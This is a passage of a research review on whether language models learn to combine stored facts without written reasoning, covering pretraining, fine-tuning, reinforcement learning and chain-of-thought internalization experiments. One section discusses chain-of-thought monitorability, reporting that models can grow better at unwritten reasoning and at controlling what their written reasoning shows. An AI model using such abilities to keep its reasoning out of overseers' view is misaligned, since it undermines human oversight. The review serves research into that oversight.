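Allen-Zhu's tests of base models, which have had no fine-tuning, give a much less encouraging result. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text that language models had partly rewritten. Some were ordinary transformers, and the rest were linear models, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size.

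Allen-Zhu then tested the models on the same-birth-year puzzle described earlier, which is only seven short sentences long. Guessing among the three stated years gets 33.3%. At 1 trillion tokens, every kind of model except the 8B transformers scored within five points of guessing. The 8B transformers reached only about 50%, even though Allen-Zhu used the better of two learning rates for each model.

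A score of 50% could come from solving a quarter of the puzzles and guessing the rest (0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.5), or from ruling out one wrong year each time and choosing between the other two at random. Either way, the ability is fragile, because most of the advantage over guessing disappeared when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text among the sentences. With that much text in between, the same models could still retrieve a directly stated birth year at least 99.5% of the time, so the extra hop was the problem. Results were no better with other wordings, with other facts such as cities and colleges, or with networks that combined attention with linear layers.

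The rise from chance at 3 billion parameters to 50% at 8 billion is some evidence that the skill grows with model size, because the training data were the same. But it is only indirect evidence about whether a model can connect Ann's brother to his birth city from memory, because the puzzle's facts are in the prompt, and a model can be poor at using those while being good at using facts in its weights. In Allen-Zhu's experiments, linear models stored facts well, and some could operate on stored knowledge about as well as transformers, but they were much worse at retrieving facts from a long prompt.

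It also seems to conflict with the finding of Balesni and colleagues that Llama 3 8B Instruct can sometimes combine two facts from its prompt. Allen-Zhu's 8B transformers have the same number and width of layers as Llama, so size can't explain the difference, but training might. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, the next version of the model, on about 15 times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu used. Llama's training text was also a different mixture, and the Instruct version had been through fine-tuning, which Allen-Zhu deliberately left out. The tests also used different questions, one about a spouse's birthplace and the other about people who share a birth year. Any of these differences could explain Llama's better result, but the result would support the view that the skill comes from pretraining only if the cause is the amount or kind of pretraining text.

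The strongest models can clearly combine facts given in the prompt. When Greenblatt put tables of all the facts needed for each hop in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and over 75% of the four-hop questions. It did far worse when it had to recall the facts from its weights. The tables reduce each hop to finding a matching string, so this result is little evidence about recall, but it does show that larger models can perform very differently from 8B models.

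### Pretraining loss and unwritten reasoning

OpenAI has compared unwritten reasoning with how well its models predict text. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. This is the same quantity as the pretraining loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

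Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models whose base version had a lower perplexity reasoned better without a chain of thought. Some changes to the network's design also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could instead make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought shows. The researchers treat both abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard it is to oversee a model by reading its reasoning.

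This pattern fits the view that latent reasoning comes mostly from pretraining. The blogger draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence and reports a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the fine-tuned model can do without writing out its reasoning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Astra, with its much longer chains of unwritten steps, appeared during the faster period, which also fits this view.

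However, a correlation with perplexity doesn't identify the cause. Perplexity falls when developers enlarge the network, train it for longer or choose better text. If the better text contains more passages that use facts as second hops, the form of the data could explain the improved reasoning, which is the third view. The correlation also doesn't show that fine-tuning can't teach the skill. Reinforcement learning usually rewards models for answers they reach after writing out their reasoning, so it does little to train them to reason without writing the steps down.

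When models differ in design, lower perplexity doesn't guarantee that a model can reason in two steps. All of Allen-Zhu's 8B linear models predicted Wikipedia text better than the plain 8B transformer, with perplexities between 9.2 and 9.5 against its 9.6. Yet the linear models stayed near chance on the same-birth-year puzzle, while the transformer reached about 50%. Perplexity may still be a useful guide within one family of models, where the design changes little.

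### Why released models cannot settle the question

Greenblatt's results and the Astra test show that models that have been both pretrained and fine-tuned can now combine many facts without writing out their reasoning. The results can't show which stage of training produced this ability, because the companies don't disclose enough about training. A developer might have put two-hop questions into pretraining, continued pretraining or SFT, and outsiders couldn't tell which from the finished model. Testing a base model would separate the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning, but outsiders normally have access only to the final version of a commercial model.

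It is hard to tell why newer models score differently from older ones. Opus 4.5 is newer than Opus 4 but scored lower on Greenblatt's chains of facts. It might have fewer parameters, different pretraining text or fine-tuning that relies more on written reasoning, and any of these could explain the lower score. The comparison between Astra and Sol is hard to interpret for the same reasons, and those two models may also differ in design.

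With natural facts, nobody outside the company knows the training history that mattered most in the controlled experiments, such as how often a model has read about the winner of a particular Nobel Prize, or whether the text ever reached that fact through another one. A model may do well because it has a general way of combining facts, or because its pretraining was so large that it has already used most well-known facts as second hops. Only the second explanation predicts that a much stronger model should still fail on the couples that Balesni and colleagues invented, because training would state Hay's birthplace only on its own. Repeating that experiment on a 2026 model would therefore be more informative than another high score on natural facts.

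The most direct test would be to pretrain matched models with and without two-hop examples, save checkpoints along the way, and fine-tune every checkpoint the same way. Allen-Zhu puts the cost of one 8B run on a trillion tokens at about $100,000, and even a run of that size on ordinary web text produced only the first signs of two-hop reasoning. Most of the controlled evidence still comes from small models trained on invented data because they are far cheaper.

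## How much later training it takes to teach the skill

Allen-Zhu argues that a short stage after pretraining can't add a skill the model lacks, that LoRA fails because it can't change the weights enough, and that full fine-tuning also fails unless it runs about as long as pretraining did. Allen-Zhu therefore advises developers to mix retrieval and multi-hop questions into pretraining from an early stage, with simple two-hop examples appearing well before the first trillion tokens, though competition mathematics can come later. Elsewhere in the same paper, Allen-Zhu makes the milder claim that adding the skill later is "costly, though not impossible".

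Allen-Zhu bases this on two earlier papers. One reports the parity and ranking experiments, where fine-tuning worked once the training group was large enough. The other, on correcting errors in school mathematics, compares early and late training directly.

### Error correction in school mathematics

Allen-Zhu and three co-authors published this experiment in 2024 as *How to Learn From Mistakes on Grade-School Math Problems*. A program generated word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in a film studio, with solutions that work out one quantity per sentence. Models trained on these solutions make most of their mistakes by starting on a quantity before they have everything they need to compute it, and they can't erase the quantity's name once they have written it.

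To teach models to recover from mistakes, the researchers made "retry data". At the start of each sentence in a solution, the program had a 20% chance of inserting a quantity that couldn't be computed yet, followed by a marker meaning "go back". The solution then continued correctly. The training problems needed up to 15 operations in an easier set and up to 21 in a harder one, and the tests included longer problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

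| Training | Average over all tests | 23 operations (easier set) | 32 operations (harder set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free solutions only | 91.8 | 77.7 | 84.0 |
| Error-free, then smallest LoRA on retry data | 85.2 | 63.3 | 71.9 |
| Error-free, then best LoRA on retry data | 92.9 | 79.0 | 86.8 |
| Error-free, then full fine-tuning on retry data | 96.9 | 88.3 | 95.6 |
| Retry data from the start | 96.2 | 91.6 | 91.7 |

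The best of 14 LoRA settings closed a quarter of the gap between the first row and the last. The LoRA runs used about as many steps as pretraining, so their failure shows the effect of changing too few weights and gives little evidence about the effect of training too briefly.

Full fine-tuning did teach the skill, using as many tokens of retry data as the model had already seen of error-free data. This model therefore had twice as much training as the one in the last row. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also pretrained a model on retry data alone for the doubled length. They report that full fine-tuning did no better than this, but they don't say it did worse. The fine-tuned model had seen only half as much retry data, all of it late in training, so starting late seems to have done little harm.

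The comparison also doesn't show that a shorter run of full fine-tuning would fail, because it includes only one length, equal to that of pretraining. Error correction might take a run 5% as long as pretraining, or 50%. In SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon, the stages after continued pretraining are about 0.3% to 2% as long as everything before them.

Another result in the paper shows that some skills can be added with a very small change to the model. With a rank-8 change to the embedding layer alone, a model pretrained on error-free solutions could classify with 99% accuracy whether the quantity it had just named was ready to compute. Its internal state already contained nearly all of that information. How much later training a skill takes therefore depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining, as the experiments with Nadia's favourite programming language also suggest.

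### From written solutions to stored facts

The mathematics models write out every step, and each problem states all its numbers, so they never have to recall a fact about a particular person. Error correction is also the same procedure on every problem. Latent two-hop reasoning requires both a procedure and each fact to be stored where the second hop can use it. It could be harder to teach in later training than error correction, because the work grows with the number of facts.

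The length of pretraining is a strange unit for measuring how much later training a skill needs. In the mathematics experiment, every pretraining token came from the same kind of problem. A commercial model is trained on trillions of tokens, most of them unrelated to any given skill, and there is no obvious reason why including more court judgments should make it slower to teach the model to combine 100,000 facts. Feng and colleagues taught OLMo 7B a new second hop with examples covering 80 people, while teaching a far smaller model to answer the parity questions took examples covering tens of thousands. Neither amount looks like a fixed fraction of pretraining.

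Allen-Zhu's advice also concerns a slightly different skill, because the recommended "in-context reasoning examples" supply the facts in the prompt, as in the same-birth-year puzzle. Allen-Zhu expects such practice to prepare a model's internal states for reasoning while it is still acquiring knowledge, but the paper doesn't test whether the practice helps a model combine facts in its weights. Karmim and colleagues treat the two as separate problems because earlier work found that the failures with stored facts don't occur when the facts are in the prompt.

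### Damage to facts already stored

If LoRA changes too little, developers can train all the weights, but this can destroy facts stored in them. Karmim and colleagues found both problems in a model pretrained without compositional text. With LoRA ranks from 8 to 32 in the attention layers and from 32 to 128 in the embedding layer, two-hop accuracy never rose above 8%, even for exposed people. Full fine-tuning raised it to 99% for exposed people, but the model then recalled only 1% of single facts about held-out people, compared with 93% after LoRA.

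The 99% accuracy is probably mostly due to memorisation. Karmim and colleagues don't separate people whose questions were in the fine-tuning data from those whose weren't, and accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1%. The fine-tuning also wasn't especially short, since it took about two hours, a quarter of the pretraining time.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) pretrained an eight-layer transformer on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on biographies of 1,000 to 16,000 new people. Within the first few hundred steps, the model forgot much of what it had learned about the original people and learned almost nothing about the new ones. It forgot more when there were more new people. With longer training, it did begin to learn about the new people.

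Fine-tuning takes longer partly because it must first undo the model's overconfidence. As soon as the model learns facts about individuals in pretraining, it also begins to give confident wrong answers about people it has never read about. The damage seems to occur in the feed-forward networks, since the attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning and Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the main effects in a toy network with no attention.

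Mixing some of the original biographies into the fine-tuning data (replay) helped the model recover by the end of training but didn't prevent the early drop. The damage didn't occur when the fine-tuning data contained only people from pretraining.

This last finding seems to conflict with the forgetting that Karmim and colleagues saw, since their fine-tuning also used only people from pretraining. But their fine-tuning data had 600,000 two-hop questions whose answers the model had never read. If the model memorised those answers one by one, it was learning 600,000 new facts, which could overwrite old ones just as new biographies do. If so, a dataset that teaches a general method should do less damage than one that leads the model to memorise answers. Karmim and colleagues could have tested this explanation by replaying the held-out people's biographies during full fine-tuning, but they report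 no such run.

### Staged and mixed fine-tuning

The order of fine-tuning examples can matter as much as the total amount. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues invented 10,000 people for *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, a paper for a Japanese conference in March 2026, and gave each person a single biography with six facts in a fixed order. They taught these biographies to Llama 3.2 3B in two ways. In staged training, the model learned all the biographies first and then trained on questions about half the people. In mixed training, it received the same biographies and questions shuffled together.

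The table shows how often each model correctly answered questions about the other half, in the order in which the biographies give the facts.

| Fact | Staged | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9 | 89.0 |
| Birth city | 47.8 | 89.4 |
| University | 21.7 | 79.4 |
| Job | 19.1 | 74.5 |
| Employer | 16.4 | 64.8 |
| Blood type | 31.3 | 51.3 |
| All six | 35.9 | 74.7 |

The amount of training can't explain much of this. Mixed training took 10,571 steps of 32 examples, or about 338,000 examples. Staged training took 6,820 steps of 32 and then 400 steps of 256, or about 321,000. If the shuffled data kept their natural proportions, the mixed model saw the questions more often. But the staged model answered all of its practice questions correctly, so the problem was not simply too little practice. It also still completed the biographies correctly more than 97% of the time.

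Allen-Zhu and Li had found a similar advantage for mixed training in a model trained from scratch. Here both versions are fine-tuning of an already pretrained model, so the benefit of mixing doesn't depend on doing it in pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model represents a request for a fact. In a biography, the model predicts a person's employer after reading four other facts about that person, while in a question it has only the name and the word "company". They trained simple classifiers to predict the answer from the model's internal state in each setting. In the staged model, a classifier that worked on questions did much worse on full biographies. The gap nearly disappeared when they cut the biography down to the sentence about that fact. A similar mismatch can affect the bridge entity in a two-hop question.

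Still, these questions need only one fact, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models could answer them after staged training when the biographies varied in wording and order. Zhang and colleagues kept the order fixed, which makes staged training look worse than it has to be.

In these experiments, success seems to depend on how many weights can change, how many different facts and wordings the examples cover, and whether the training data keeps including the old facts alongside examples that use them. A long LoRA run failed where full fine-tuning succeeded, and two fine-tuning runs on the same data gave very different results. These results make it hard to defend a rule based on whether the training stage is called pretraining or fine-tuning.

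### Supervised fine-tuning on multi-hop questions

Some recent results appear to show that ordinary SFT easily teaches multi-hop reasoning. For *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote over 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, which three 7B models had not read about in pretraining. They compared SFT, continued pretraining on articles about those events, and retrieval, which puts relevant passages in the prompt. Each question had four options, so guessing gets 25%.

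| Model | No training | Articles only | Retrieval | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

The SFT models wrote out no steps before a small added output layer chose an option directly from their internal state, so any reasoning was latent. The models were also trained with only a rank-16 LoRA for 20 passes over the questions. If these scores reflected two-hop reasoning over new facts, they would be strong evidence against Allen-Zhu's claim.

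But Yang and colleagues did little to exclude shortcuts. They cut the articles into short chunks and had two language models write questions about every chunk. They trained on one model's questions and tested on the other's, so a training question and a test question could ask about the same fact in different words. The SFT models apparently never read the articles, so they could learn about an event only from the training questions, which may often have contained the answer to a test question.

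The model may also have guessed some answers from the options. Llama 2 7B Instruct scored 32.6% on events it had never read about, so some questions were guessable, and training on thousands of similar questions could teach a model to guess better. The study also didn't test the single facts separately or leave any facts out of the training questions. The result shows that SFT prepares a model well for a particular kind of test, but it's weak evidence about latent two-hop reasoning.

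*Omanic* (2026) analyzes more carefully what such training adds. After SFT on multi-hop questions, models did better when answering without instructions to reason step by step. They became much more certain of the answer to the fourth step of a question but only slightly more certain of the answer to the first. The paper interprets this to mean that the models already had most of the facts and that SFT taught them to carry information from one step to the next. If so, the skill would take little training to add late, at least for facts the model knows well. However, part of the analysis gives the model the right answers to all the earlier steps, so it doesn't need to find the bridge entity. Greater certainty also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is right more often.

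### Reinforcement learning on invented worlds

Reinforcement learning can teach models to combine facts, a skill that carries over to new material, at least when they write the steps down. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained four small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" Each question came with articles about all 25 people in an invented world. The model reasoned in writing, and its reward depended only on its final answer.

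After training on about 10,000 questions about invented worlds, which contain no real facts, the models did better on five sets of questions drawn largely from Wikipedia. The smallest model's scores rose 56% to 131% relative to their starting values. It also wrote more correct intermediate answers as training went on, although the training didn't reward these directly. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same invented questions improved performance on the invented worlds but not on the real-world sets.

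This is good evidence that a short stage of late training can improve a model's general habit of chaining facts. It conflicts less with Allen-Zhu's account than it may seem to, because the models had already been trained extensively on reasoning and may have had the skill in a weaker form. Allen-Zhu accepts that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities a base model already has, and that prolonged training can sometimes extend them.

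Kabra and colleagues put every fact in the prompt, so their results also can't show whether reinforcement learning would work for facts in weights. A model learning latent reasoning this way would seldom earn a reward while it was still guessing at Hay's birthplace. The same problem kept reinforcement learning from storing two-digit secrets. Kabra and colleagues included easy questions partly so that their models would earn rewards early.

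### Removing the written steps gradually

Another approach starts by having the model write out its reasoning, which models learn easily, and gradually removes the written steps during fine-tuning. The model then has to do those steps internally, which researchers call implicit chain of thought.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove that it can work on a problem that is otherwise very hard to learn. The input is n bits, each +1 or −1. The answer is the product of k of them,

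y = ∏ bⱼ, for j in S,

where the learner isn't told which k positions make up the set S. (This is called parity too, but it has nothing to do with recalling birth months.) With only inputs and answers to learn from, gradient-based training needs a number of examples that grows exponentially. With written intermediate products, the number grows only polynomially.

When k = 8, the full written solution has seven steps. It multiplies the bits in four pairs, then multiplies those products in two pairs, and then multiplies the last two. Training begins with all seven steps visible. The second stage blanks out the first four, and the third blanks out the next two, leaving only the answer. At each stage, one more layer of the network computes the steps that have been removed. This takes three stages, compared with seven if the steps are removed one at a time. The trained network answers in a single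 pass, and training needs only polynomially many examples, as it does with full written solutions.

However, the network in the proof could not store facts about people, because its feed-forward part is a fixed function and its attention depends only on the positions of the bits. Its task requires processing an input but not recalling any facts.

*Learning through Internalization* (2026) tests the method on simulated machines that change state with each symbol they read. Transformers couldn't learn to give the final state when trained on it directly, but they learned it easily with written steps, and often kept perfect accuracy after training gradually removed the steps. On inputs unlike those in training, they did clearly worse than models that still wrote the steps. Even networks with one layer sometimes succeeded, and extra width helped more than extra depth. A one-layer network can't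 look up one fact and then use it to look up another, so a model trained this way doesn't necessarily carry out internally the steps it used to write.

*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) reports a related problem in models that reason in their internal states instead of in words. As training replaced the last written steps, the models' answers changed less when the question required different reasoning. Accuracy can rise while a model relies less on the intended steps. In a two-hop question, the equivalent would be learning a direct link from Ann to Leeds.

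Neither the proof nor the simulated machines involve facts in weights. To try gradual removal on such facts, one could first train the model on "Ann's brother is Ben, and Ben was born in Leeds" and later drop Ben's name. Allen-Zhu and Li, and also Balesni and colleagues, instead mixed examples with and without the intermediate fact from the start. Gradual removal might work better for the families in training. It's harder to see how it would help with a new family, because it would do nothing to store the new birthplace in the part of the model where the second hop takes place.

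### Early, late or throughout

Settling the question of timing would require comparing models given the same two-hop examples about stored facts at the start of pretraining, near the end, or in a separate fine-tuning stage, with the same total number of tokens. None of the experiments described here does this. The error-correction study comes closest, but it concerns written mathematics and the amounts of retry data differ. The study of worked mathematics solutions kept their number fixed, and delaying them until 40% of the way through training hurt performance very little.

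Two-hop examples can probably also come too early. Zucchet and colleagues found that their model first learned which answers are common, then went through a long plateau before it began to learn facts about individuals. For N people, the plateau ended after about 0.43 × N^0.81 steps, or roughly 4,800 steps for 100,000 people. A two-hop example shown before then can teach the model little about combining facts about individuals, because it hasn't learned any yet. Feng and colleagues also found that training on consequences before the underlying facts left their model unable to work out new consequences.

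The plateau also offers some support for Allen-Zhu's view. During it, the attention layers learn to fetch a fact about a named person. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. Training on a small group of people first and adding the rest later also led the model to store more facts in total. So early data can prepare a network to store later facts efficiently. Early two-hop examples might likewise lead it to store later facts in a form that a second hop can use, but this is a guess, since the experiments tested only single facts.

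Spreading the examples through pretraining, as Allen-Zhu recommends, avoids having to choose when to introduce them. It also lowers the risk of forgetting, because the model keeps training on its old facts alongside the new examples.

### What developers can do now

A developer about to pretrain a model can reasonably follow Allen-Zhu's advice. The evidence that early examples are necessary is thin, but a small share of them is unlikely to do harm. Karmim and colleagues' models did lose single facts, but most of the text in their training mixtures was compositional. If the aim is to combine facts stored in the weights, some examples should leave those facts out of the prompt, and the examples should cover many kinds of bridge entity, including years and other numbers.

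For facts that arrive after pretraining, it seems better to change how the training text presents them than to add more two-hop questions about other people. The text can mix plain statements with indirect references, such as the passages that gave Copperton a colour, and with passages in which the new fact follows from a description instead of a name. This need not take much training. At about 15 tokens per statement, ten versions each of a million facts come to 150 million tokens, a thousandth of Olmo 3's continued pretraining. Nobody has shown that ten versions are enough. Replaying older text during this training should limit the damage to other facts. Test questions should concern facts that no compositional example has used.

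When accuracy matters more than speed, the model can write the fact before answering. This worked for parity and for Russ and Hay, although Llama needed fine-tuning on examples of written reasoning to do it well. The written fact also lets a person check which brother the model used.
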